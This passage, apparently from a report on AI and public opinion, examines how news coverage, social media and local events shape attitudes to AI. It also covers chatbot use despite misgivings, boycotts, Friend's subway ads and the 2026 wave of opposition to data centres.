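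Piper and Pearman also had the models extract a moral from each story and checked whether it included a cautionary idea such as risk, privacy or accountability. Morals from North American AI articles were 15.1 points more likely to include one than morals from AI articles in the other regions. Adjusting for tone reduced the gap to 5.0 points, which suggests that about two-thirds of the extra caution is associated with the region's generally negative style of news. However, a model may rate an article as negative because it warns about AI, in which case adjusting for tone removes some of the caution the researchers were trying to measure. The comparison with other subjects is therefore better evidence than the adjusted gap.

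The choice of newspapers matters too. The North American sample was the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, the Washington Post and Canada's Globe and Mail. One of the two Chinese sources was China Daily, which the Communist Party controls and which has little freedom to criticise a technology the government promotes. But Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues, who compared 12 countries in *Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), also found North American news relatively negative, so the pattern doesn't depend on these 12 organisations.

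The tone also varies with the subject and with who is speaking. In Piper and Pearman's North American articles, stories about politics were the most negative, and those about the media, entertainment and law were also gloomy. Stories about healthcare, retail and finance were generally more positive. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading US dailies, found a cautious tone overall but a more positive one when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it.

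Coverage of AI in health is positive outside newspapers as well. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about chatbots and similar AI in health, dating from December 2022 to December 2024. The discussion was generally positive and became more so over that period. The risks people mentioned mostly concerned wrong information, and people rarely explained that these systems generate new text rather than look up answers. Posts on TikTok and Reddit, where most content comes from ordinary users, mentioned risk the least. Someone who learns about AI and health from these platforms could underestimate the dangers, an example of attenuation.

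American outlets on the left and right also warn about different risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* sorted articles on AI's negative effects by type of risk and grouped the US outlets by political leaning.

| Risk covered | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious people or groups | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
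| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination more than left-leaning ones did, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They complained that chatbots favour left-wing sources and that Google's Gemini portrayed America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turns down applicants of colour. Readers on both sides could therefore worry about biased AI but want opposite remedies.

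Global news coverage of AI appears to be getting more negative. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report for the media-analysis company CARMA, examined 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026. It found that 47% were positive, down from 57% in 2025, and 28% were negative, up from 13%. Reporters had turned to cybercrime, lawsuits, job losses and the use of AI in war. Some of the change may come from the sample, which covered 45 countries and territories in 2026, compared with 37 the year before according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*.

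CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries. Trust in AI rose from 26% to 30% while coverage became more negative. Sanchis suggests that the media's portrayal of AI as a "trusted partner" was persuading people, but also that people were relying more on their own experience than on headlines. The survey can't show which is right. Either way, the overall tone of the news can't have been the main influence on trust that year, or trust should have fallen.

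### Why Swiss people became less accepting of AI

A Swiss survey happened to measure public opinion before and after the release of ChatGPT. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, weighting both samples to match the adult population. Respondents read a definition of AI that excluded film robots, then rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make each of seven decisions, such as granting a loan, diagnosing a patient or releasing a prisoner. They also said how much control humans should have.

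Across the seven decisions, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers about AI rose from 24% to 30%. The share of answers in favour of humans deciding without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. Even in 2023, two-thirds of answers were in favour of some mixture of human and AI, so opinion became more cautious but did not turn against AI in general.

The change was larger among French speakers than among German speakers, especially on medical questions. Acceptance in the table runs from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 5 (definitely acceptable).

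| Question | German speakers, 2022 | German speakers, 2023 | French speakers, 2022 | French speakers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI for diagnosing a patient | 2.76 | 2.63 | 2.75 | 2.33 |
| Acceptance of AI for deciding to stop a therapy | 2.17 | 2.03 | 2.11 | 1.68 |
| Only a human should decide to stop a therapy | 28% | 32% | 30% | 56% |

Baumann and colleagues suggest that French- and German-language media in Switzerland framed AI differently. This is plausible because French and German speakers live under the same federal government and had access to the same chatbots, but follow different news. Baumann and colleagues also show that AI's share of Swiss news tripled during the boom.

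But they counted articles without measuring their tone, and they didn't compare French with German coverage or ask respondents what they had read. The media explanation is therefore a conjecture. The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to news, such as their local hospitals and politics. And by the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT, so some may have become warier after watching it make mistakes.

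Part of the difference between the language groups could also be chance. The drop in acceptance for diagnosis was statistically significant among French speakers but not among German speakers, which doesn't establish that the two drops differed. Based on the published regression results, the gap between the groups widened by 0.32 points, with a margin of error of about 0.38. There is stronger evidence of a widening gap in how much human control people wanted, for both diagnosis and therapy, so the difference between the groups is probably at least partly real.

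Researchers could test the media explanation by having people who don't know the survey results rate the tone of French-language and German-language articles, month by month. If the French-language coverage were no more negative than the German, the explanation would be hard to defend.

### What happens when people read about AI in an experiment

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI news. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for three experiments between February and June 2024, 9,300 in the US and 1,500 in the UK. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI destroying humanity, about its present harms (such as bias and misinformation), or about its benefits. A control group read nothing.

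In the first experiment, five headlines about human extinction raised people's average rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 7% of the scale's range. In the third, the increase was 0.25 points.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, as some critics of AI companies argue. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All groups in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than extinction.

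*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study by organisations that campaign on AI, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern about AI than messages about extinction. This may be because people can picture losing a job much more easily than the end of humanity, and because it's easier to raise concern about something people already think will happen.

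A longer text can change several opinions at once. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, participants had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinion had changed than if it hadn't, though that ratio doesn't show how large the change was. The articles didn't clearly change how much people feared losing control of AI, and they made little or no difference to views on whether AI will replace human workers.

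Everyone in that group read the alarming articles, and the analysis compared their answers before and after reading, with no control group. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted, or answered differently simply because they had spent half an hour thinking about AI.

In the better-designed main part of the study, Hou and colleagues randomly assigned 718 other people to read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems. One version described AI in human terms, with phrases such as "how they think", and the other presented the same content in more mechanical language. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions, which suggests that what an article reports matters more than whether the writer makes AI sound human.

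Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Hou and colleagues report following up with participants, so it is unclear how long these effects last. Research on other subjects is mixed. In 2018 Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported that newspaper opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is about 8% of the scale, close to the 7% for the extinction headlines, and an effect remained a month later. But Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2010 that when people meet opposing messages weeks apart, the latest one often has the most influence because the effect of the first has faded.

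Opposing messages can also cancel out. In 2004 Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault showed that frames that changed people's opinions when presented alone had much less influence when people heard both sides. People who heard both mostly relied on the values they already held. Someone who reads about an AI cancer test on Monday and an AI fraud on Tuesday hears both sides, so experiments with only one frame probably overstate the effect of ordinary news. They could also understate it, because participants read for a few minutes, while real readers may see similar stories for years.

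A panel study can cover longer periods. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues found that people's use of technology news predicted how their support for AI changed in a nationally representative US panel. However, regular readers of such news may differ from other people in ways that explain the change.

### What other people seem to think

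People also judge AI by what they believe others think of it, and social media give a distorted picture of what others think. In 2019 Pew Research Center reported that the most active 10% of US adult Twitter users wrote 80% of the tweets by US adults. If people with strong opinions post more often, readers will rarely see the mixed feelings that many people have.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, of whom 100 hate AI, 50 love it and 850 have mixed feelings. Those who love or hate it each post about it six times a week, and the rest each post once every ten weeks. An average week will have 600 hostile posts, 300 enthusiastic ones and 85 mixed ones. About 61% of the posts will be hostile, though only 10% of users are. If 100 users loved AI and 50 hated it instead, AI would look popular, even though most users' views would hardly differ.

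Other people's reactions to a post or article can affect how readers judge it. In a 2013 experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing website a single fake "up" vote, which raised their final ratings by 25% on average. Fake "down" votes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. In 2014, Ashley Anderson and colleagues had 1,183 Americans read a blog post about nanotechnology, followed by either polite or rude comments. The rude comments left readers more divided over how risky the technology was. Comments about AI could well have similar effects, but neither experiment tested this.

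A distorted picture of other people's views can also keep people quiet. In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who think they are in a minority avoid speaking up because they fear isolation. The minority then seems even smaller, so more of its members stop speaking. She called this the spiral of silence. The insurance clerk in Ohio may hear only enthusiasts talk about the new chatbot in staff meetings. If she concludes that all her colleagues like it, she will keep her doubts to herself, and a colleague with the same doubts will draw the same conclusion from her silence.

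People who think others agree with them are usually only slightly more willing to speak. Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 studies in 2018 and found a correlation of 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the differences in willingness. Many people speak their minds whatever the majority thinks, and others stay silent because they aren't interested.

People can badly misjudge what the majority thinks. In 2022 Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber reported that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average American estimated that support at 37% to 43%. People may make similar mistakes about AI, because the press is a poor guide to public opinion on it. According to Middle East AI News, coverage in 2025 overstated the public's excitement about AI in most of the countries CARMA surveyed. In 2026 coverage of autonomous weapons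 was overwhelmingly negative, yet more than a third of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with them.

These gaps show that coverage and opinion differ, but not that people misjudge each other's views. A pollster could test this by asking people whether they are more concerned or excited about AI and what share of the country they think agrees with them. The pollster could then tell a random half of them the true figure and see whether knowing it affects what they are willing to say in public.

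### Whether events explain both the news and the opinions

Coverage and opinion may also change together because both respond to the same events. Suppose that in a quiet month newspapers publish 200 negative articles about AI and 50% of people are concerned. After a wave of layoffs, they publish 400 and 54% of people are concerned.

Those figures would be the same if the articles had persuaded nobody and people had heard about the layoffs from their neighbours, so the figures don't show that every 100 articles make 2% of the public concerned.

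Sanchis found that 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI in the first half of 2026 mentioned job cuts. Of those articles, 52% were negative and 18% positive. Layoffs are hard to report in a positive tone, so the negative coverage is weak evidence of journalists' attitudes to AI. It is also hard to attribute the jump in concern in 2023 to more negative news, because so much else happened in AI during the same months.

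Negative coverage of AI may also be a response to public concern. In *Media Reflect!* (2024), Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka argued that news coverage reflects public opinion as well as influencing it. Editors can see which stories people read, so if readers are already anxious about AI, editors have a commercial reason to commission more stories about its dangers.

Editors' habits and politics also clearly affect what people read, so events can't explain all of the coverage. American outlets on the left and right had the same AI products and accidents to report, but they chose different ones and drew different lessons. Events also don't easily explain why North American newspapers are more negative about other subjects too.

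So far, these differences in coverage don't seem to have divided Americans much over AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that political ideology and the media people use predict their views of climate science, and of science in general, much better than their views of AI. This could mean that news has little influence on attitudes to AI. It could also mean that nearly all American outlets convey a similar unease, so people with different news habits form similar opinions and comparing them doesn't reveal the influence of news.

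The best way to separate events from coverage is to hold one constant. Switzerland's language border nearly does this, because people on both sides live through much the same events but read different newspapers. Researchers could also randomise the coverage, as Gary King and his colleagues did with small US outlets, and then survey the readers. If coin tosses decided in which weeks the outlets ran stories about AI and layoffs, any regular difference in readers' opinions would have to come from the stories, because the tosses wouldn't affect when real layoffs happened.

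## When opinion turns into use, refusal or protest

In the early 1930s, when many white Americans were openly hostile to Chinese people, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. They stopped at about 250 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. LaPiere later asked the same businesses by letter whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90% of those that replied said no. The owners lost nothing by refusing in a letter, but turning away polite customers at the desk would have been awkward and lost them money.

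Even a firm intention predicts behaviour only roughly. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and found that an average change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention led to a change of only 0.36 standard deviations in behaviour. A general opinion of AI is less specific than an intention, so it probably predicts what people do about AI even less well.

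### Using AI without approving of it

The share of Americans who say they use AI tools "often" rose from 17% in autumn 2025 to 24% by August 2026, according to Ipsos. Meanwhile, opinion of AI worsened. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a Gallup and Bentley University poll in which the share of US adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Only 9% thought it does more good than harm.

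Both trends are possible because use can reflect either acceptance or acquiescence. People who acquiesce don't approve of AI but use it because it is convenient, their employer expects it or it was switched on by default.

Many people who use chatbots seem to value them more for their usefulness than for enjoyment. When Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users how much they enjoy using chatbots, 36% said a great deal or a fair amount, 38% said some, and 25% said not too much or not at all. Only 16% said chatbots make them happier, while 61% said chatbots help their productivity.

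Published totals also show that many people use AI despite misgivings. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots and at least 61% think AI is advancing too quickly. Those shares add up to 127%, so at least 27% of young adults do both. By the same reasoning, at least 14% use chatbots and expect AI to be bad for society. These are the smallest overlaps the totals allow, so the true ones are probably larger.

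It is harder to tell how much AI use employers are responsible for. Among employed chatbot users, 63% use chatbots for work, but Gottfried and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone had told them to. Ipsos reports that half of employed Americans see ChatGPT or similar tools in their workplace, and that two-thirds of workers expect AI to make working life worse. A pollster could ask people whether they would still use AI if their employer didn't care, and whether they would turn off AI search summaries if they could, and the same person might answer yes to both.

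Some people's acceptance of AI is closer to resignation. Blue Rose Research's *POLLING MEMO* (2026), written for the campaign group Climate Power, found that voters expect companies to build AI data centres whether or not communities object. People who think they can't stop a data centre have little reason to oppose it at a council meeting.

### Who refuses, and why

About half of US adults (51%) don't use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues asked them how far each of five reasons explained this.

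| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concerned about how companies will use personal information | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't trust the accuracy | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

People can be uninterested in AI without opposing it. A retired plumber, for example, may have no use for a chatbot but nothing against it. Concerns about privacy and accuracy are closer to objections, but the survey's list left out jobs, the environment and the use of artists' work without permission, so it can't show how many people refuse on principle.

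Adults under 30 are the least likely to refuse to use AI, though 48% of them expect it to harm society, a higher share than in any other age group. Whether people use AI probably depends more on habit, and on having a job or coursework that a chatbot can help with, than on whether they approve of it.

About two-thirds of non-users say they are unlikely to start within a year, or roughly a third of all adults. But a fifth say they are at least somewhat likely to. If all of that fifth did start and nobody gave up, the share of adults who use chatbots would rise from 49% to 59%. That would be about as fast as recent growth, which came to 16 points in the 18 months before the survey, or nearly 11 points a year. (The wording changed from "ever used" to "ever use", which makes this comparison approximate.)

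Fear of being judged could become more important. Wilkins cites Derek Leben, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, who says people who dislike AI increasingly scrutinise its use by friends, family and colleagues. For now, disapproval may be more likely to make users keep quiet about their chatbots than to make them stop using them.

### Threatened boycotts and actual sales

Half of US consumers told Gartner they prefer brands that avoid generative AI, but they gave up nothing by saying so, much like the owners who replied to LaPiere's letters. The response is milder when people are asked about a particular campaign. In VML marketing agency research reported by Digiday, only 21% said they would like a campaign less if they learned that AI had made it.

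Sales and cancellations would be better evidence, but AI companies seldom publish cancellation figures. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, up from 34% who said a year earlier that they had ever used it. Some people must have quit during that year, but a larger number started using it.

In April 2025 the language-learning app Duolingo announced that it would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Many users said online that they were deleting the app. Duolingo still had 40% more daily users in the second quarter than a year before, though its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told investors that the backlash was one reason growth was at the low end of the company's forecast. The boycott apparently slowed growth, but by far less than the comments suggested.

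Boycotts can increase sales for a while. In 2020 the head of Goya, a US food company, praised President Trump, and opponents called for a boycott and criticized the company loudly online. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales meanwhile rose by 22%, because supporters bought more, but that the increase disappeared within three weeks. AI has no comparably loyal supporters, so a boycott of an AI company might go differently.

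Refusing to buy AI is also difficult when it is built into other products and services. A person can easily cancel a chatbot subscription, but they might have to change their search engine, phone and bank to avoid AI altogether.

### Graffiti, complaints and deliberate provocation

On September 25, 2025, the start-up Friend began advertising throughout the New York subway. The company sells a $129 pendant that listens to its wearer all day and sends them messages about what it hears. afaqs!'s *AI startup Friend's New York subway ad blitz met with vandalism, backlash* reports more than 11,000 cards inside trains, 1,000 platform posters and 130 other panels. The ads carried promises such as "I'll never bail on our dinner plans". Within days, people had torn some down and written "surveillance capitalism" and "AI trash" on others.

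Friend's 22-year-old founder, Avi Schiffmann, said he wanted the graffiti. He spent $1 million of roughly $7 million in venture capital on the campaign, and said the posters had so much white space because he expected people to write on them (Roytburg, 2025, *People destroyed the 'friend.com' AI necklace ads with graffiti*). He later posed for photographs in front of defaced posters. "The picture of the billboard is the billboard," he said (Tangermann, *Cocky AI CEO Does Photoshoot in Front of His Subway Ads*).

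Schiffmann may have exaggerated how much he planned. He admitted in a second article, *I tried the viral AI 'Friend' necklace everyone's talking about* (Roytburg, 2025), that he hadn't been sure the graffiti would happen. But provocation was clearly part of the marketing, as it was for Artisan's "Stop hiring humans" billboards.

There is little evidence that the campaign sold pendants. About a week after it began, Friend had sold some 3,000 units in total and shipped 1,000, for revenue of about $348,000. If the campaign had produced all of those sales, it would have cost $333 for each $129 pendant, but some of the sales must have come earlier and others may have followed. Particle.news' *Friend's NYC Subway Blitz Is Defaced as CEO Calls Backlash "Entertaining"* reports that Schiffmann told Business Insider website traffic and sales had jumped, but his statement is the only evidence given.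 The product may also have limited sales. When Roytburg wore a pendant for two weeks, it often couldn't hear her and usually took 7 to 10 seconds to answer.

The graffiti shows that some people felt strongly enough to risk a fine, but it is poor evidence of how many New Yorkers dislike AI. Millions of people use the subway, and a few hundred with marker pens could deface many posters, especially ones designed to be written on.

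Companies have also withdrawn adverts made with AI. In December 2025 McDonald's in the Netherlands removed an AI-generated Christmas advert after many complaints. Coca-Cola's AI-made Christmas adverts of 2024 also drew heavy criticism, but the company released new ones in 2025. Taking down a video takes minutes and costs little, so a withdrawal may only mean that the company thought the advert wasn't worth arguing over.

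Online creators have also faced complaints about AI. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI invited creators to a luxury retreat in New York's Hudson Valley. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* reports that audiences criticised attendees for promoting the company, citing AI's effects on jobs and the environment, and the power of technology firms. It also reports that viewers accused the YouTuber Hank Green of letting ChatGPT write a script. He denied it, but published a policy limiting his own use of AI.

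### What turns dislike into action

Many people dislike AI, but protests are rare and focus on a few targets. In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that grievances are common in every society, and that whether people act on them depends more on money, time and organisation than on how aggrieved they are. A 2012 study by Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet of 20 US communities facing proposed energy projects supported this. Few communities seriously opposed the projects, even though residents of all 20 had something to worry about.

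People seem most likely to act on their opinions about AI when they can see a target that harms them or their neighbours, somebody organises them, and the decision can still go their way. An organiser matters because residents have little to gain by acting alone, since one letter won't stop a building. As a group, they can share the work of reading planning documents, collecting signatures and hiring a lawyer.

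| Target | Visible? | Local cost? | Organiser? | Could protest change the decision? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI search summaries | On each person's own screen | No | No | Not easily | Most adults read them |
| Friend's subway posters | Yes | Slight | No | Unlikely, since Friend had bought the space | Graffiti |
| McDonald's Dutch advert | Yes | No | None needed | Yes, cheaply | McDonald's removed it |
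| A proposed data centre | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes, until it has its permits | Many cancellations and new restrictions |

The McDonald's case shows that protest can succeed even when no local community is harmed and nobody organises it, if the company loses little by giving in. A company with billions of dollars at stake has far more reason to resist, and opponents need to do more than post angry comments to change its mind.

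### Data centres as a test

Data centres are buildings full of computers, and the largest new ones train and run AI models. They use a lot of electricity and often water. Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,512 US adults for Pew Research Center in January 2026 (*How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas*).

| Effect of data centres on | All adults: mostly good | All adults: mostly bad | Heard a lot about them: mostly bad | Heard a little: mostly bad |
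|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home energy costs | 6% | 38% | 67% | 42% |
| The environment | 4% | 39% | 63% | 48% |
| Quality of life nearby | 6% | 30% | 51% | 35% |
| Local jobs | 25% | 15% | 26% | 16% |
| Local tax revenue | 23% | 12% | 23% | 13% |

People see drawbacks for their own bills and neighbourhoods, as the account predicts. They are more positive about jobs and taxes, but not enough to outweigh these concerns. A resident quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that the bill for new infrastructure "doesn't go to the developer" but to the utility's customers.

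The people who have heard most about data centres are also the most critical of them, whereas people who have heard a lot about AI as a whole are slightly more positive than those who have heard a little. The difference may arise because much of the news about data centres concerns disputes over bills, water and noise, and few people have had a good experience with one to offset that news. Concern could also be causing the awareness, since residents fighting a nearby project are likely to read about data centres. People who have heard only a little are also more likely to say they aren't sure, which lowers their share of negative answers.

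Opposition to local data centres grew during 2026. Wilkins cites a Politico survey in which the share of US adults who would oppose a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 41% in July. TechRadar reports an August poll of 2,045 registered voters in which 75% opposed one near their community and 4% strongly supported it, down from 13% a year earlier. The levels differ because the questions were different, so the trends are more informative. Americans also object to data centres more than to some widely feared facilities. In the Gallup survey, seven in ten opposed a local AI data centre and 53% opposed a nuclear power plant, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*.

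Almost half of Gallup's respondents (48%) were strongly opposed. Jones predicted in May that such strong opposition would lead to grassroots activism and lawsuits, and by then it already had. Fortune reported that Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 by the end of March. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), these groups had learned a "playbook" from one another. The number of groups then barely grew, reaching 843 by the end of June, perhaps because most places with a project to fight already had a group.

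### How many projects opponents have stopped

Three organisations keep count of the projects, and their totals differ widely.

Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the largest count of cancellations, from the publication's research service, Heatmap Pro. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports a narrower count from the climate-services company Relae. Data Center Watch's count also includes delays. Its total for 2025 comes from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026), and its second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

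| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | not given | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled after sustained local opposition | not given | at least $260 billion |
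| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Cancelled after sustained local opposition | not given | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped by community opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

For the same three months, Heatmap Pro's estimate is twice Relae's. Heatmap Pro thinks even this figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. All three organisations sell research or services to businesses that might worry about local opposition, which gives them some reason to publicise large numbers. Still, each count that covers both years is much higher for 2026 than for 2025. Relae counted 16 projects, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025.

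Besides opposition, power constraints and shortages of grid equipment can hold up data centres, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). The article also reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the 140 projects planned for completion in 2026 would be late. As of February, Sightline had only nine cancellations in its database, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A developer who can't get electricity may withdraw just as residents start to protest, and a tracker could then attribute the withdrawal to the protest.

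Relae's breakdown reduces that doubt. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects and ruled out four more through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Officials therefore made a public decision in at least 11 cases. This fits the idea that people act when a decision is still open, since many town councils vote on land use but none votes on whether ChatGPT may operate.

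Heatmap Pro also found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled. That figure may overstate the chance that protest will stop any given project. Residents may organise most readily against weak proposals, such as those without a secure water supply, and a tracker is less likely to include protests that fade away.

Meanwhile, the building boom has continued. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 US projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. Heatmap Pro's $260 billion equals about 9% of that. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* reports that construction in the main North American markets reached a record 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, up 25% in a year. Many of those projects got their permits before the opposition grew, so construction could still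 slow.

### From town halls to state capitols

Whalen (2026) reports in *Voters across the country reject data centers* that by late evening on November 3, 2026, 33 local ballot measures to restrict data centres had passed or were ahead. Supporters of data centres had won one vote, in North Dakota. Some measures banned data centres, while others paused them, limited their energy use or only advised officials. In Ohio, residents of 21 municipalities turned to local votes, and a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped many of them draft the wording.

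These places aren't a random sample of the country, because people put such measures on the ballot where opposition is already strong. But the results do show that opponents turn out and win in both Democratic and Republican towns. That wasn't certain from polls, since Gramlich and colleagues found that 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought data centres were bad for the environment.

Whalen also cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is well above the 35% who had called AI one of their most important issues in October, but NBC's question combined AI with data centres, and voters could call these a major factor even if they cared more about prices.

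Opponents have had less success at the state level. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year. According to S&P Global, legislators in 14 other states had by then considered bans or delays; six had failed and a governor had vetoed one. A statewide ban affects builders, towns that want the tax revenue, and the many voters who live nowhere near a proposed site. The same article describes a local victory in July, when protests and lawsuits led a developer to abandon a 2,100-acre project beside a Civil War battlefield in Virginia.

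Some governments now pause data center development before they receive a proposal. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes officials from Alaska to Florida doing this while they write rules on land, water and electricity. Many people also want AI itself regulated, and most Americans think it is advancing too fast, but they have no such direct way to act on those views. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in developing more advanced systems, which towns have no power to enact.

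### How businesses have responded

Some brands now advertise that they do without AI. Digiday reports that the clothing company Aerie and the soap brand Dove have promised not to use it in their adverts. Porsche commissioned a hand-drawn holiday film, and the Christian campaign He Gets Us shot its 2026 Super Bowl advert on film, with real people. Gartner predicts that by 2027 a fifth of brands will market their business and products as AI-free.

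A general promise not to use AI is hard for a brand to keep. Justin Booth-Clibborn, an executive at the animation company Passion, told Digiday that such a promise is "very dangerous" because AI is used everywhere, including in research and planning. A company that bans AI images may still have used a chatbot to draft the brief. People react much worse to a false denial than to an honest admission, so a narrow promise such as "we don't use AI-generated people" is safer.

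Many advertisers overestimate how much younger consumers like AI-made adverts. In a survey by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, and the consultancy Sonata Insights, 82% of advertising executives believed that younger consumers felt positive about such adverts, but only 45% of those consumers did.

Companies building data centres have more at stake and have started to offer host towns more. *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей* (in English, "AI cannot win people's affection"; Сизов, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that technology companies are promising these towns guaranteed jobs and investment in clean water. In one Louisiana parish, the benefits included $50,000 bonuses for teachers. Unlike adverts about AI curing diseases, these offers directly address the local drawbacks of data centres.

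Politicians are under pressure both for and against data centres. Сизов reports that the Republican Senate campaign committee warned leading AI companies in August that data centres were hurting the party's chances in Ohio. TechRadar reports that President Trump, by contrast, attacked communities that block the centres.

### Whether the campaigns have changed minds

AI companies have tried to improve their image through Super Bowl adverts and sponsored creators. Branch's *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (July 2026) warned readers to expect more attempts to win them over. Branch argued that the industry had created its own problem, because its executives had spent years saying that AI would replace jobs and might threaten humanity. Companies that have told people to expect layoffs will struggle to reassure them about work, particularly as two-thirds of Americans already distrust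 such assurances from industry and government leaders.

There is no sign so far that these campaigns have improved opinion. Pew found that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited, a figure that had barely moved in three years, though Tangermann (2026) took it as proof of failure in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*. The rise from 31% to 39% in the share who see more harm than good is stronger evidence that opinion has worsened. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the campaigns, which may have prevented a larger fall or contributed to the one that occurred.

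The effect of the local offers will be easier to judge, because companies make them in some towns and not in others, and the towns then vote. But companies are likely to offer the most where they expect the strongest resistance. If a company makes a generous offer and still loses the vote, the money may have made no difference, or the company might have lost by a wider margin without it.
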